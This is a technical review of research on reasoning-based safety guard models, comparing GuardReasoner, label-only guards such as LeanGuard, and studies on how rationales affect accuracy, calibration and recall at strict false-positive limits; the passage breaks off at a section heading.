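The term for R trains the model to write the rationale, and the term for Y trains it to give the verdict after the rationale. GPT-4o's rationales always argue for the given label, so a model that has read one can usually copy the verdict from it. Most of the judging therefore has to happen while the model writes the rationale, at whichever word commits it to a verdict.

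The last stage concentrated on hard cases. Liu and colleagues sampled several outputs for each training example and kept the examples on which the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They found more such examples using three further models, each trained on part of the data. From each example they took one right and one wrong output and trained the model to prefer the right one, a method called direct preference optimization. The loss for each pair is

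−α log σ(A − B)

A measures how much more probable the right output has become since this stage began, and B measures the same for the wrong output. The function σ turns A − B into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as A − B grows. The weight α ranges from 0.8 for examples the model usually got right to 1.2 for those it usually got wrong. An output counts as right if its verdict matches the label, even if its rationale is poor.

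### The reported gains and a weak baseline

The 8B GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 84.09 over the three tasks, which covered 13 test sets. GPT-4o scored 78.62 when prompted to think step by step, and Llama Guard 3, which Meta built on the same 8B model, scored 63.25. Among competing models, WildGuard, a 7B guard that returns only labels, scored highest at 81.96, slightly more than the 1B GuardReasoner's 81.75.

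These competing models differ from GuardReasoner in more than reasoning, so the ablation is better evidence of reasoning's effect. Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama models on the four collections without rationales. The table compares these models' F1 scores with those of GuardReasoner before preference training.

| Size | Training | Harmful prompts | Harmful replies | Refusals | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
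| 1B | Labels only | 70.74 | 77.99 | 68.10 | 72.28 |
| 1B | With rationales | 78.57 | 78.46 | 85.99 | 81.01 |
| 3B | Labels only | 78.05 | 66.78 | 73.38 | 72.74 |
| 3B | With rationales | 80.00 | 79.30 | 86.51 | 81.94 |
| 8B | Labels only | 66.13 | 79.75 | 56.57 | 67.48 |
| 8B | With rationales | 80.35 | 80.03 | 89.64 | 83.34 |

(Liu and colleagues give the 1B label-only mean as 74.71, but their three task scores average 72.28.)

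Rationales appear to add between 9 and 16 points. Liu and colleagues say that both kinds of model trained on the same number of examples, but their counts differ slightly. They list 129,825 examples without rationales and 127,544 with them, because ToxicChat has 5,082 in the first set and 2,801 in the second. A difference of less than 2% could hardly explain such large gaps.

The label-only scores are more suspicious. The 8B model did worse than the 1B model, though larger models normally do better. Liu and colleagues also trained an 8B model on WildGuard's labels alone, and it scored 87.65 on refusals. Adding the other three collections lowered that score to 56.57. If those collections lacked refusal labels, they may have trained the model to skip that task, which would make the rationale version look better for a reason unrelated to reasoning. Refusals account for 70% of the total gap between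 the two versions at 8B. On harmful replies, rationales added less than half a point at 1B and 8B, but 12.5 points at 3B.

Preference training added another 0.7 to 1.0 points to the average. Liu and colleagues gave this stage only to models that reason, so the gain might come from the extra training on hard cases, which a label-only guard could also receive.

### Removing only the reasoning

Every example in the GuardReasoner corpus has both a rationale and labels, so a researcher can delete the rationale and keep everything else. Na (2026) did this with two models in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. Na trained one version of each model to write the rationale and then the verdict, and another to write only the verdict. Both versions used the same data, optimizer and schedule, and made one pass through the corpus. Na ran each version with three random seeds and scored it on GuardReasoner's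 test sets. The table gives the average F1.

| Starting model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

On Llama, reasoning made almost no difference. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.4, so the true difference could be about 0.9 points in either direction. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit, but not one as small as the gain from GuardReasoner's preference training.

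Reasoning lowered T5's score by 7 points. Na suspects the cause was exposure bias. In training, T5 predicted the verdict from GPT-4o's rationale, but in use it had to generate its own rationale, and an early error there could affect the verdict. Na therefore treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence.

The Llama result also explains much of GuardReasoner's ablation. At 1B, Na's reasoning model scored 81.35, about the same as the 81.01 that Liu and colleagues' model scored before preference training. But Na's label-only model scored 81.42, about 9 points more than Liu and colleagues' label-only model. Almost all of the benefit that Liu and colleagues found from reasoning at 1B therefore seems to come from comparing it with an unusually poor label-only model.

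The same figures help answer the objection that one pass through the data is too little to learn to reason. Liu and colleagues made three passes and adjusted every parameter, yet before preference training their model did no better than Na's. The released GuardReasoner-1B, which went through every training stage, scored 82.05 in Na's tests, so the whole procedure gained at most 0.63 points over one pass of label-only training.

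Na's comparison changes both how the model is trained and what it writes when used, so a benefit from one change could have offset a harm from the other. To separate the two effects, Na would have had to test the rationale-trained model when it output only its verdict.

### The small encoder

ModernBERT-large, the best model in Na's table, is an encoder, so it can't write a rationale. It reads the whole text at once and interprets each word using all the others. Na added three small classifiers to it, one for each task, and released the result as LeanGuard. LeanGuard beat or tied GuardReasoner-1B on 9 of the 13 test sets, and Na reports a large lead in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

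This result is weaker evidence about reasoning than the Llama comparison, because the encoder has a different architecture and newer pretraining. Na therefore claims only that a small label-only model can match the reasoning guard. But Na overstates one point in the paper's conclusion, that reasoning fails to help on a fixed base at both 1.24 and 3 billion parameters. At 3 billion, Na reports a score for the released GuardReasoner-3B (82.50) but not for a label-only model built on the same base.

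Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the reasoning guard's computation, partly because it is a smaller model and partly because it writes no rationale. Liu and colleagues compared two 8B models on the same hardware, serving many queries at once. The reasoning model took 35.8 milliseconds per query, and the label-only model took 13.9.

### Reasons for a verdict already reached

One possible explanation for why a rationale would leave the verdict unchanged comes from information theory. A guard writes its rationale from the conversation alone, so the rationale can't contain any information about the correct label that isn't already in the conversation. In symbols, I(Y; R | X) = 0, where X is the conversation, R is the rationale, and Y is here the correct label. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality.

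That argument is insufficient, as Na acknowledges. Writing out intermediate steps can make an answer easier to compute without adding information. For example, the digits of 8,633 determine whether it is prime, but most people have to try some divisions before they find that it is 89 times 97. The theorem also applies to mathematics problems, yet Zhu and colleagues found that rationales helped a great deal with those.

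Na therefore measured how often the rationale affects the verdict. If a guard's final verdict differs from its initial judgment of a message in a share ε of cases, the rationale can correct a wrong initial judgment in at most that share. To estimate ε, Na had the guard write several new rationales for each input and took the majority verdict, which differed from the original in 5.08% of cases.

However, this test compares verdicts given after different rationales and includes none given without a rationale. Someone who factors 8,633 twice will probably get the same answer both times, but they still needed to do the divisions. We would expect stable verdicts if the reasoning were useless, but also if it were useful and reliable.

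A 5% change is also not necessarily small. Suppose a guard's initial verdict is wrong on 150 of 1,000 messages. If reasoning changed 51 verdicts and every change was a correction, it would remove about a third of the errors. The Llama comparison is a better reason to doubt that reasoning does this, because such corrections should have raised the reasoning model's score.

Na (2026) resampled the rationales of a 3B version of GuardReasoner in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a follow-up on guards that also read images. Resampling changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. The length of a rationale had almost no correlation with whether the verdict was correct (−0.03). Na takes this as further evidence that the reasoning does little, but if difficult messages lead to longer rationales, the extra reasoning could be helping just enough to offset the difficulty.

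For the other test in the first study, Na used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. Na trained the probe to recognize harmful verdicts from the guard's state as it gives its verdict, then applied the probe to earlier points in the rationale. The probe's confidence that the verdict would be "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start of the rationale and at the end. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is settled before it writes the rationale.

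The flat line fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The guard has already begun to write by the time of the early reading. An average can also stay at 0.67 while confidence rises on some messages and falls on others. And the probe may be detecting harmful subject matter rather than a decision. In the message about the neighbour's dog, the model would represent poisoning from the first line to the last, whatever its verdict. A stronger test would change the internal state early and check whether the verdict changed too.

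Still, Na's interpretation is plausible given how Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner. GPT-4o wrote the training rationales to fit known labels, and preference training rewarded only the final verdict. Neither stage specifically taught the guard to make an initial judgment, find a problem with it and revise it. The result may not apply to a guard trained on reasoning that was written without access to the labels.

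### Whether the tests could reveal a benefit

Na's second explanation for the null result is that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores. LeanGuard reached 81.43 with only a quarter of the training data, and it matched GuardReasoner-1B when reading only the first 512 tokens of each conversation. A single number computed from the encoder's internal state ranked a harmful text above a harmless one 92.6% of the time.

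All of the training data came from WildGuard, BeaverTails, Aegis and ToxicChat, and the test portions of these four collections supply about two thirds of the test examples. A guard can do well on these examples by learning how each collection's annotators tend to label. Rationales could still help with texts from other sources, but an average drawn largely from these four collections would mostly hide the benefit.

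Errors in the test labels are another limit. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to re-examine cases in which GuardReasoner disagreed with the official label. After the corrections, the 8B model's average rose from 84.09 to 90.98. This procedure favours GuardReasoner, since the annotators reviewed only its apparent mistakes and could read its arguments. But even if only some of the corrections are right, label errors could easily change scores by more than the point or less that separates many guards.

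### Errors in the training labels

Na also tested robustness to label noise by mislabeling a random share of the training examples. The table shows the average F1 of two label-only models.

| Model | No added errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard (395 million parameters) | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 |
| T5-base (220 million parameters) | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels corrupted, and T5 lost about 1.6. With 10% of its labels corrupted, LeanGuard still matched a GuardReasoner-1B trained on uncorrupted labels.

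These results show that a label-only guard can tolerate a lot of random error in its training labels. They can't show that rationales make a guard more fragile, because Na did not train any model on rationales for the corrupted labels. Na argues that a rationale would justify a wrong initial judgment instead of correcting it, but this argument relies on the same resampling and probe evidence. T5 also learned from labels alone, so rationales can't explain its steeper decline.

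A direct test would be to corrupt the labels, have GPT-4o write rationales for the corrupted labels, and train the same model with and without the rationales. The rationales might do further harm by giving the model about 200 words of argument for each error. They might also help, because a rationale for calling a cake recipe harmful would have to be strained or plainly false, which might make it harder for a model to learn than the rationales for correct labels.

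Real errors are also less random than Na's. Annotators rarely call a cake recipe harmful, but they often disagree about messages like the one about the dog. When mistakes cluster in one kind of message, a model can learn the mistakes as if they were a rule, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out.

### Evidence from larger models

Na's comparison covers models of up to 1.24 billion parameters, while many guards have 7 or 8 billion. Earlier work gives some reason to expect a different result at that size, since Ludan and colleagues found that larger models generally did better with explanations.

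In *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025), which extends the method to images, the GuardReasoner team found that 3B and 7B models trained with reasoning detected harmful prompts better than models trained without it. Na's follow-up partly supports this finding. The 3B GuardReasoner-VL model scored 78.71 on prompts, compared with 75.91 for Na's 2B label-only guard, but was slightly behind on replies, at 76.56 against 77.31. The two guards have different base models, so the difference on prompts may not be due to reasoning.

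*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) compares two models built on Llama-3.1-8B. One learned from WildGuard's labels alone, and the other also learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that the study found reasoning can help guards learn from less data and generalize better.

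Scores that Islam and colleagues collected for two other guards fit this pattern. Both guards use Llama-3.1-8B and were trained on Aegis 2.0, a newer version of the Aegis collection. The guard that reasons scored 85.7 on Aegis 2.0 and 83.4 on WildGuard, while the one that returns only labels scored 86.8 and 82.1. The reasoning guard did slightly worse on familiar data and slightly better on unfamiliar data, but the two guards come from separate projects and may differ in other ways.

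*RealGuard* comes closest to repeating Na's comparison at 8B on GuardReasoner's own corpus. Its developers took the finished GuardReasoner models and continued training one copy on labels alone and another on rationales. The rationale copy scored 0.5 points higher at 1B, 0.2 lower at 3B and 0.7 higher at 8B. It was better at detecting refusals at every size, by 1.1 to 2.3 points. On harmful prompts and replies, the label-only copy scored higher in four of the six comparisons. But both copies started from a model already trained on rationales, so the label-only copy may have kept some of what it learned from them.

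### When the training loss decides the outcome

Islam and colleagues ran a more revealing experiment at the 8B scale. They suspected that the usual loss wastes a guard's reasoning because a long rationale reduces the verdict's weight in the loss. Their alternative averages the loss within each part of the output, then adds these averages, with the verdict weighted ten times as heavily as the reasoning.

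They trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on three collections and tested each version on all three. The table gives the F1 of the verdicts.

| Trained on | Tested on | No reasoning, usual loss | Reasoning, usual loss | Reasoning, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 | 83.94 | 83.63 | 86.77 |
| Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard | 82.81 | 79.84 | 83.30 |
| Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | 71.53 | 58.72 | 70.44 |
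| WildGuard | Aegis 2.0 | 81.68 | 80.95 | 81.83 |
| WildGuard | WildGuard | 87.95 | 87.37 | 89.22 |
| WildGuard | ToxicChat | 71.92 | 67.44 | 65.90 |
| ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 | 73.74 | 47.03 | 75.83 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuard | 70.25 | 70.07 | 73.50 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 81.25 | 52.61 | 83.31 |

Reasoning lowered the score in all nine comparisons with the usual loss, by more than 26 points in two of them. With the new loss, the reasoning model beat the model without reasoning in seven of the nine. In both exceptions, the models were tested on ToxicChat after training on other datasets.

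Islam and colleagues also tried a more elaborate format, in which the guard writes one argument that a prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then weighs the two. With the new loss, this version beat the model without reasoning in eight of the nine comparisons. It took about ten times as long per prompt as a guard that doesn't reason.

These losses under the usual method are much larger than anything Na saw on Llama. The source of the reasoning may partly explain the difference. GPT-4o was given the labels when it wrote GuardReasoner's rationales, so they always agreed with the verdict. Islam and colleagues had the 8B model write its own reasoning without seeing the label. Some of that reasoning presumably argued for the wrong verdict, so the model would have been trained on text whose reasoning contradicted its verdict. Even after training with the new loss, the more elaborate version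 sometimes contradicted itself in this way. Two people checked 200 of its outputs and found that its final weighing of the arguments agreed with its verdict only about 85% of the time.

The experiment doesn't include a model trained with the new loss but without reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the new loss. Such a model might improve too. Its output contains the label, the words that make a prompt unsafe and a lot of fixed formatting, so the usual loss dilutes its label as well.

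## Catching harm when few false alarms are allowed

Na and most guard model developers compared models by F1 at a default threshold. Operators whose traffic is mostly harmless need a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, and reasoning can make a model much worse at catching harm at that threshold.

In 2025, researchers at Apple trained a safety model to reason before giving its verdict. At the default threshold, it caught 77% of harmful texts but also flagged 15% of safe ones. When the threshold allowed only 1% false positives, it caught about 14% of harmful texts, compared with 40% when it gave its verdict without reasoning first.

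### One guard in two modes

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested models on judging whether a prompt or reply is safe and on hallucination detection, which means checking whether an AI system's answer agrees with the documents it drew on. They ran every model both with reasoning on, so that it wrote out its reasoning before giving a label, and with reasoning off, so that it gave the label immediately.

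Eight of the models had no special training for either task. Five were general Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and three were built to reason at length (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1). For the safety task, Chegini and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's training data. For the hallucination task, they used two sizes of Lynx, an existing detector built on Llama.

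Moving a threshold requires a numerical score as well as a label. The researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, up to the label, and measured the probabilities the model assigned to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. The score is the probability of "Unsafe" divided by the sum of the two. If "Unsafe" had a probability of 0.72 and "Safe" 0.24, the score would be 0.72 / 0.96 = 0.75. With reasoning on, they did this after the model had finished reasoning, so the score reflects its confidence given that reasoning.

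The table gives the results for the fine-tuned Llama guard, averaged over nine safety test sets. The ranking score is the probability that a random unsafe text gets a higher score than a random safe one.

| Measure | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Ranking score | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 19.8% | 3.7% |
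| Recall at 1% false positives | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 3% false positives | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 62.6% | 46.0% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the guard's recall was higher without reasoning on all nine test sets. On XSTest, it caught 78.2% of harmful replies without reasoning and none with it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, recall was higher with reasoning on two sets.

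The accuracy gain overstates how much reasoning helped, because accuracy depends on the default threshold of 0.5 and the guard ranked texts better overall without reasoning. On OpenAI's moderation data, for instance, reasoning raised accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered the ranking score from 0.950 to 0.921. A better threshold would probably have recovered some of that accuracy with no extra computation.

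On the safety task, reasoning also lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate in all eight models without special training, by 2 to 24 points. It raised accuracy in six of them, but by less than a point in three of those.

### How wrong verdicts come to look certain

Chegini and colleagues show, token by token, how an 8B Llama without safety fine-tuning judged a safe request for the script of a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools. Before the model had written anything, it gave a 9% probability that the request was unsafe. This fell to 0% as the model described a creative project that might be educational, then rose and fell several times as the reasoning turned to missing context. Once the reasoning mentioned people vulnerable to scams, the probability stayed above 90%. It ended at 99%, although the reasoning had identified nothing harmful in the request, only that the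 topic might attract someone gullible.

The score climbed in the same way when averaged over many false alarms, including in the fine-tuned guard. But this average covers only safe texts that the model ended up flagging, so it had to finish high and is weaker evidence than it seems. The distribution of all the scores is more convincing. With reasoning on, most of the fine-tuned guard's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. With reasoning off, many more fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts tended to have less extreme scores.

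The rising scores are hard to reconcile with Na's flat probe readings, which led Na to conclude that a reasoning guard reaches its verdict before it writes. But Na averaged over a wider range of inputs, where rises and falls could have cancelled out. Na also measured the model's internal state, whereas Chegini and colleagues asked the model for its verdict.

Invented numbers show why extreme scores ruin a strict threshold. Suppose a guard scores 100 unsafe and 1,000 safe texts in each mode.

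| Score | Unsafe texts, reasoning off | Safe texts, reasoning off | Unsafe texts, reasoning on | Safe texts, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30 | 2 | 85 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 700 | 15 | 960 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the guard catches 85 unsafe texts with reasoning on and 70 with it off, and raises 40 false alarms instead of 60. But suppose the operator allows only 10 false alarms. With reasoning off, a threshold of 0.90 meets that limit exactly and still catches 50 unsafe texts. With reasoning on, the 40 false alarms have the same score as the 85 correct detections, so any threshold that excludes the false alarms also excludes the detections, and recall drops to zero. Real scores are rarely tied this completely, but they can be close enough together to have a similar effect.

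Reasoning can therefore correct many mistakes and still make strict filtering harder. In one of Chegini and colleagues' examples, an 8B Llama model without reasoning flagged 1,095 safe texts at the default threshold. Reasoning cleared 705 of them but caused 63 new false alarms, leaving 453. With a 1% limit on false alarms, performance depends on how many of those 453 score as high as the truly harmful texts.

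Language models show the same tendency in other kinds of judgment. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that when models grade other models' answers, written reasoning often concentrates their grades more sharply on one value, and removing it often improves their judgments. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that longer reasoning can raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy, though the paper limits this claim to small models and tasks designed to trap them.

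### What the training contributed

Chegini and colleagues also give scores for Llama-3-8B before they fine-tuned it, so it is possible to see what the training changed.

| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Recall at 1%, reasoning off | Recall at 1%, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |

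Before fine-tuning, reasoning made little difference to recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. Fine-tuning raised this recall by 8.2 points with reasoning off and lowered it by 15.7 points with reasoning on. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points with reasoning off and rose by 2.9 points with it on.

The paper's appendix describes a single fine-tuning run, with three passes over about 127,600 examples that all included reasoning. Both modes therefore appear to use the same weights, although the paper does not state this explicitly. If they do, 40.0% and 13.8% belong in the two bottom cells of the table of training and use, and comparing them measures the effect of writing a rationale.

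The gain of 8.2 points over the original Llama could come from either GuardReasoner's labels or its rationales, because the original Llama had learned from neither. Showing whether the rationales helped would require a third model, trained on the same labels without rationales, and Chegini and colleagues did not train one.

GuardReasoner's data may explain why fine-tuning made the scores more extreme when the guard reasoned. Suppose annotators label messages like the one about the neighbour's dog unsafe 70% of the time. A model trained only on labels minimizes its loss on such messages by giving them a score of 0.7. But GPT-4o's rationales always agree with the label, so after a rationale for "unsafe", a score of 1 minimizes the loss. The model may still be unsure which rationale to write, but a score read after the rationale doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

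This explanation fits the opposite changes in recall, but no one has tested it directly. The fine-tuned guard was also never trained to give a verdict without reasoning, and the unfamiliar format may have lowered its accuracy and made its scores more moderate. The training data cannot be the whole cause, because reasoning also reduced recall in models that were not trained on that data.

### Guards that learned only labels

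Na's first study, which introduced the small label-only encoder LeanGuard, compared it with the reasoning guard at the same limit of 1% false positives. LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts, and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. LeanGuard's F1 was only about a point higher than GuardReasoner-1B's.

The two guards differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in reasoning, so the gap of nearly 35 points can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Na also had to choose how to extract a score from the reasoning guard, and used the probability of the "harmful" verdict. A fairer test would apply the 1% limit on false alarms to Na's two matched Llama models.

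In the follow-up on guards that read images, Na found that 99.8% of a 3B reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. At 1% false positives, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Rounding may have created some of the tied scores. Na ran the models in a 16-bit number format whose largest value below 1 is about 0.996. If the code also stored the probabilities in that format, it would have recorded both 0.999 and 0.9999 as 1, and keeping more digits might separate them.

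Intermediate scores help set a threshold and also show which cases to pass to a person. Na's label-only guard for images and text made errors on 17.2% of cases. When it handed over the half with the least certain scores, its error rate on the rest fell to 5.5%. If nearly all of a guard's scores are near the extremes, they give little indication of which half to hand over.

However, guards that skip reasoning don't always produce useful scores. *Safety Reconstructed* measured how often guards were wrong while more than 90% confident. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards that classify directly, made such errors much more often than LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well each label explains the text.

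### When reasoning helps at a strict limit

CovidQA, one of the hallucination test sets, is an exception to the pattern. At a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning on and 26.6% with it off. K2-Think and the DeepSeek model also gained more than 35 percentage points.

Chegini and colleagues attribute this to how few false alarms the model raised at its default threshold. Extreme scores do little harm if almost all of the high ones are correct. With reasoning on, QwQ wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers in CovidQA at that threshold, so reaching a 1% false alarm rate required only a small adjustment. On DROP, another hallucination set, it wrongly flagged 31.2%, and its recall at a 1% false alarm rate was 6.4%.

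The exception did not extend to the fine-tuned detector, the 8B version of Lynx. On CovidQA, it caught 57.4% of hallucinations at the 1% limit with reasoning and 68.8% without. Its recall with reasoning rose to 93.6% at the 3% limit, the kind of jump that many nearly tied scores produce. Over all six hallucination sets, reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 11.1 points, to 83.0%, but lowered its recall at the 1% limit from 46.5% to 35.4%. At the 5% limit, recall was slightly higher with reasoning.

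Reasoning can also improve a model's calibration on average. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are unsafe. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.368 for the ordinary model and 0.109 for the reasoning one. But the ordinary model was a weak baseline, since it flagged 85% of harmless content, and the two models have different weights.

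Average calibration also doesn't measure recall at a strict limit on false alarms. If a guard gives every text it flags a score of 0.95, and 95% of those texts are harmful, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But the operator can't use them to remove the wrong 5% without also removing the correct 95%.

### Recovering the middle of the scale

The simplest remedy Chegini and colleagues tried was averaging the scores from the two modes. If two texts both score 0.99 with reasoning but 0.80 and 0.30 with direct verdicts, their averages are about 0.90 and 0.65, which breaks the tie. The table gives their results on the safety task for the five general models.

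| Model | Accuracy: on | Accuracy: off | Accuracy: averaged | Recall at 1%: on | Recall at 1%: off | Recall at 1%: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 65.8 | 54.5 | 67.2 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 20.0 |
| Llama 8B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 78.9 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 21.7 | 33.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 81.8 | 30.4 | 32.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 24.1 | 36.1 | 33.0 |

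Averaging recovered most or all of the recall lost to reasoning, but never beat the direct verdict by more than 1.3 points. An operator who cares only about the 1% limit would do nearly as well, or better, by turning reasoning off, and would save time. Averaging is more attractive for someone who also wants the accuracy. On CovidQA, it raised QwQ's recall to 79.2%, above either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues don't report averaged scores for their fine-tuned guard, whose two modes differed most at the 1% limit.

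They also told the models to answer "unsafe" only if at least a given percentage certain. With reasoning on and 90% certainty required, QwQ's recall at a 1% false-positive rate on the ToxicChat test rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's rose from 35.9% to 55.0%. The instruction made less difference with reasoning off, but the models still did better overall that way.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse than using its token probabilities. With reasoning off, QwQ's average recall at 1% was 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with token probabilities. With reasoning on, it was 15.5% and 16.8%. In each mode, recall with stated confidence was zero on at least four of the nine test sets. Both scores ranked texts in a mostly similar order, but a model uses only a few values when it states its confidence, which creates ties.

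In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in phishing detection. They asked two general models to state the probability that an email was malicious. Across almost 40,000 emails, Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. Common recalibration methods could not help, because they stretch or compress the scale without separating tied scores. When they aimed for 1% false positives with Claude, the usual way of choosing a threshold and two recalibration methods all gave 4%.

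Their own method sets the threshold using a separate collection of legitimate emails. It lowered Claude's false-positive rate to 0.8%, but also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, because few thresholds were available and none gave a suitable false-positive rate near 1%. The recall figures in *Reasoning's Razor* are also somewhat optimistic for a working guard, because they assume the best threshold for each test set, which an operator could not know in advance.

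Repeated scoring helped GPT-4o much more. Bista and colleagues let its answers vary randomly, then compared one score per email with the average of three. Averaging raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, while false positives stayed at about 0.5%.

A reasoning guard could do something similar by writing several rationales and averaging the scores that follow them. If seven of ten rationales for the message about the dog led to a score of 0.99 and three to 0.01, the average would be about 0.70, which reflects uncertainty that no single score shows. But when Na resampled a guard's rationales, the majority verdict differed from the original in only about 5% of cases, so the average would probably stay close to zero or one for most texts. Each extra rationale also takes as long to write as the first.

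Training may offer a more direct solution. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its chance of solving a problem before it reasons, and the chance that its answer is correct after it reasons. This improved calibration on mathematics and question answering with little loss of accuracy. A guard would specifically need a score that still separates harmful texts from the most suspicious-looking safe ones after it has reasoned.

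## Explanations placed before or after the verdict

When Chegini and colleagues turned reasoning on, their models gave the verdict after a rationale that pushed most scores close to 0 or 1. A developer can keep the rationale but have the guard give its verdict first, so that the operator can read the score before the guard writes any reasoning. In the experiments that compare the two orders, putting the verdict first has usually made it more accurate.

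### What the order changes

A language model writes from left to right, and each token depends only on the tokens before it. If X is the conversation, Y the verdict and R the rationale, a guard that gives its verdict first has the loss

−log P(Y | X) − log P(R | X, Y)

When the verdict comes first, the loss term for the verdict (Y) is the same as the loss in label-only training. The term for the rationale (R) trains the model to explain a verdict it already has. In use, the rationale can't change the verdict because the model generates it afterward, and an operator who doesn't need it can stop the model after the verdict.

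The rationale can still affect the verdict through training, by the eavesdropping Caruana described. If the guard learns to predict a rationale in which "quiet for good" suggests lasting injury, it can also use that meaning when it gives the verdict.

In training, the correct verdict comes before the rationale, so the guard model can predict a stock sentence such as "This message seeks to cause harm" from the verdict alone.

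Placing the rationale last also makes it a less reliable guide to why a guard reached its verdict. *SCOTT* (2023), which presents a method for training models to reason before they answer, rejects the reverse order because a rationale written afterwards plays no part in the decision. Such a rationale may fit the verdict without describing what produced it.

A rationale written first isn't necessarily the cause of the verdict either. Na found that a reasoning guard rarely changed its verdict when it wrote a new rationale. However, a model that had learned to reason through medical exam questions did not simply choose an answer and then justify it. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability of the answer this model would eventually give. Training lowered that probability from 0.75 to 0.64 before the reasoning began, and from 0.69 to 0.49 at its lowest point during the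 reasoning.

*Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) argues that a model should answer before it explains, because small errors in a rationale written first can change the answer. Answering first was at least 50 times faster on three datasets, since the model could stop once it had answered.

### Labels and rationales as separate tasks

An influential early method trained the model to produce the label and the rationale in separate outputs, so neither had to come first. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to write rationales for training much smaller T5 models. A marker at the start of each input indicated whether the small model should produce the label or the rationale. The loss was L(label) + λ L(rationale), with λ again setting the weight of the rationales. After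 training, the model received only the label marker, so it never wrote a rationale in use.

Hsieh and colleagues compared this method with training on labels alone and with training on a single text containing the rationale followed by the label. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 220-million-parameter T5 model trained on all the available examples.

| Task | Labels only | Rationale, then label | Separate tasks |
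|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another | 88.38 | 88.88 | 89.51 |
| The same, with harder examples | 43.58 | 43.50 | 49.58 |
| Commonsense questions | 62.19 | 61.37 | 63.29 |
| Arithmetic problems | 62.63 | 63.00 | 65.50 |

Rationales helped on all four tasks when the model learned them separately from the labels, but lowered accuracy on two when the model had to write them before the label. On the first task, a model that learned them separately, using an eighth of the training examples, beat a model trained only on labels with all the examples. On the harder version, a T5 with 770 million parameters trained on 80% of the data beat PaLM itself, which was given only a few examples in its prompt.

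The quality of the rationales also mattered. When a model with 20 billion parameters, rather than PaLM, wrote them, the gain on arithmetic fell from 2.9 points to 0.4.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The model trained on separate tasks wrote no rationale at inference, and its label had a separate loss, so a long rationale could not dilute the label's training signal. Either difference might explain its advantage over the model that wrote the rationale first.

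### Scrambled rationales

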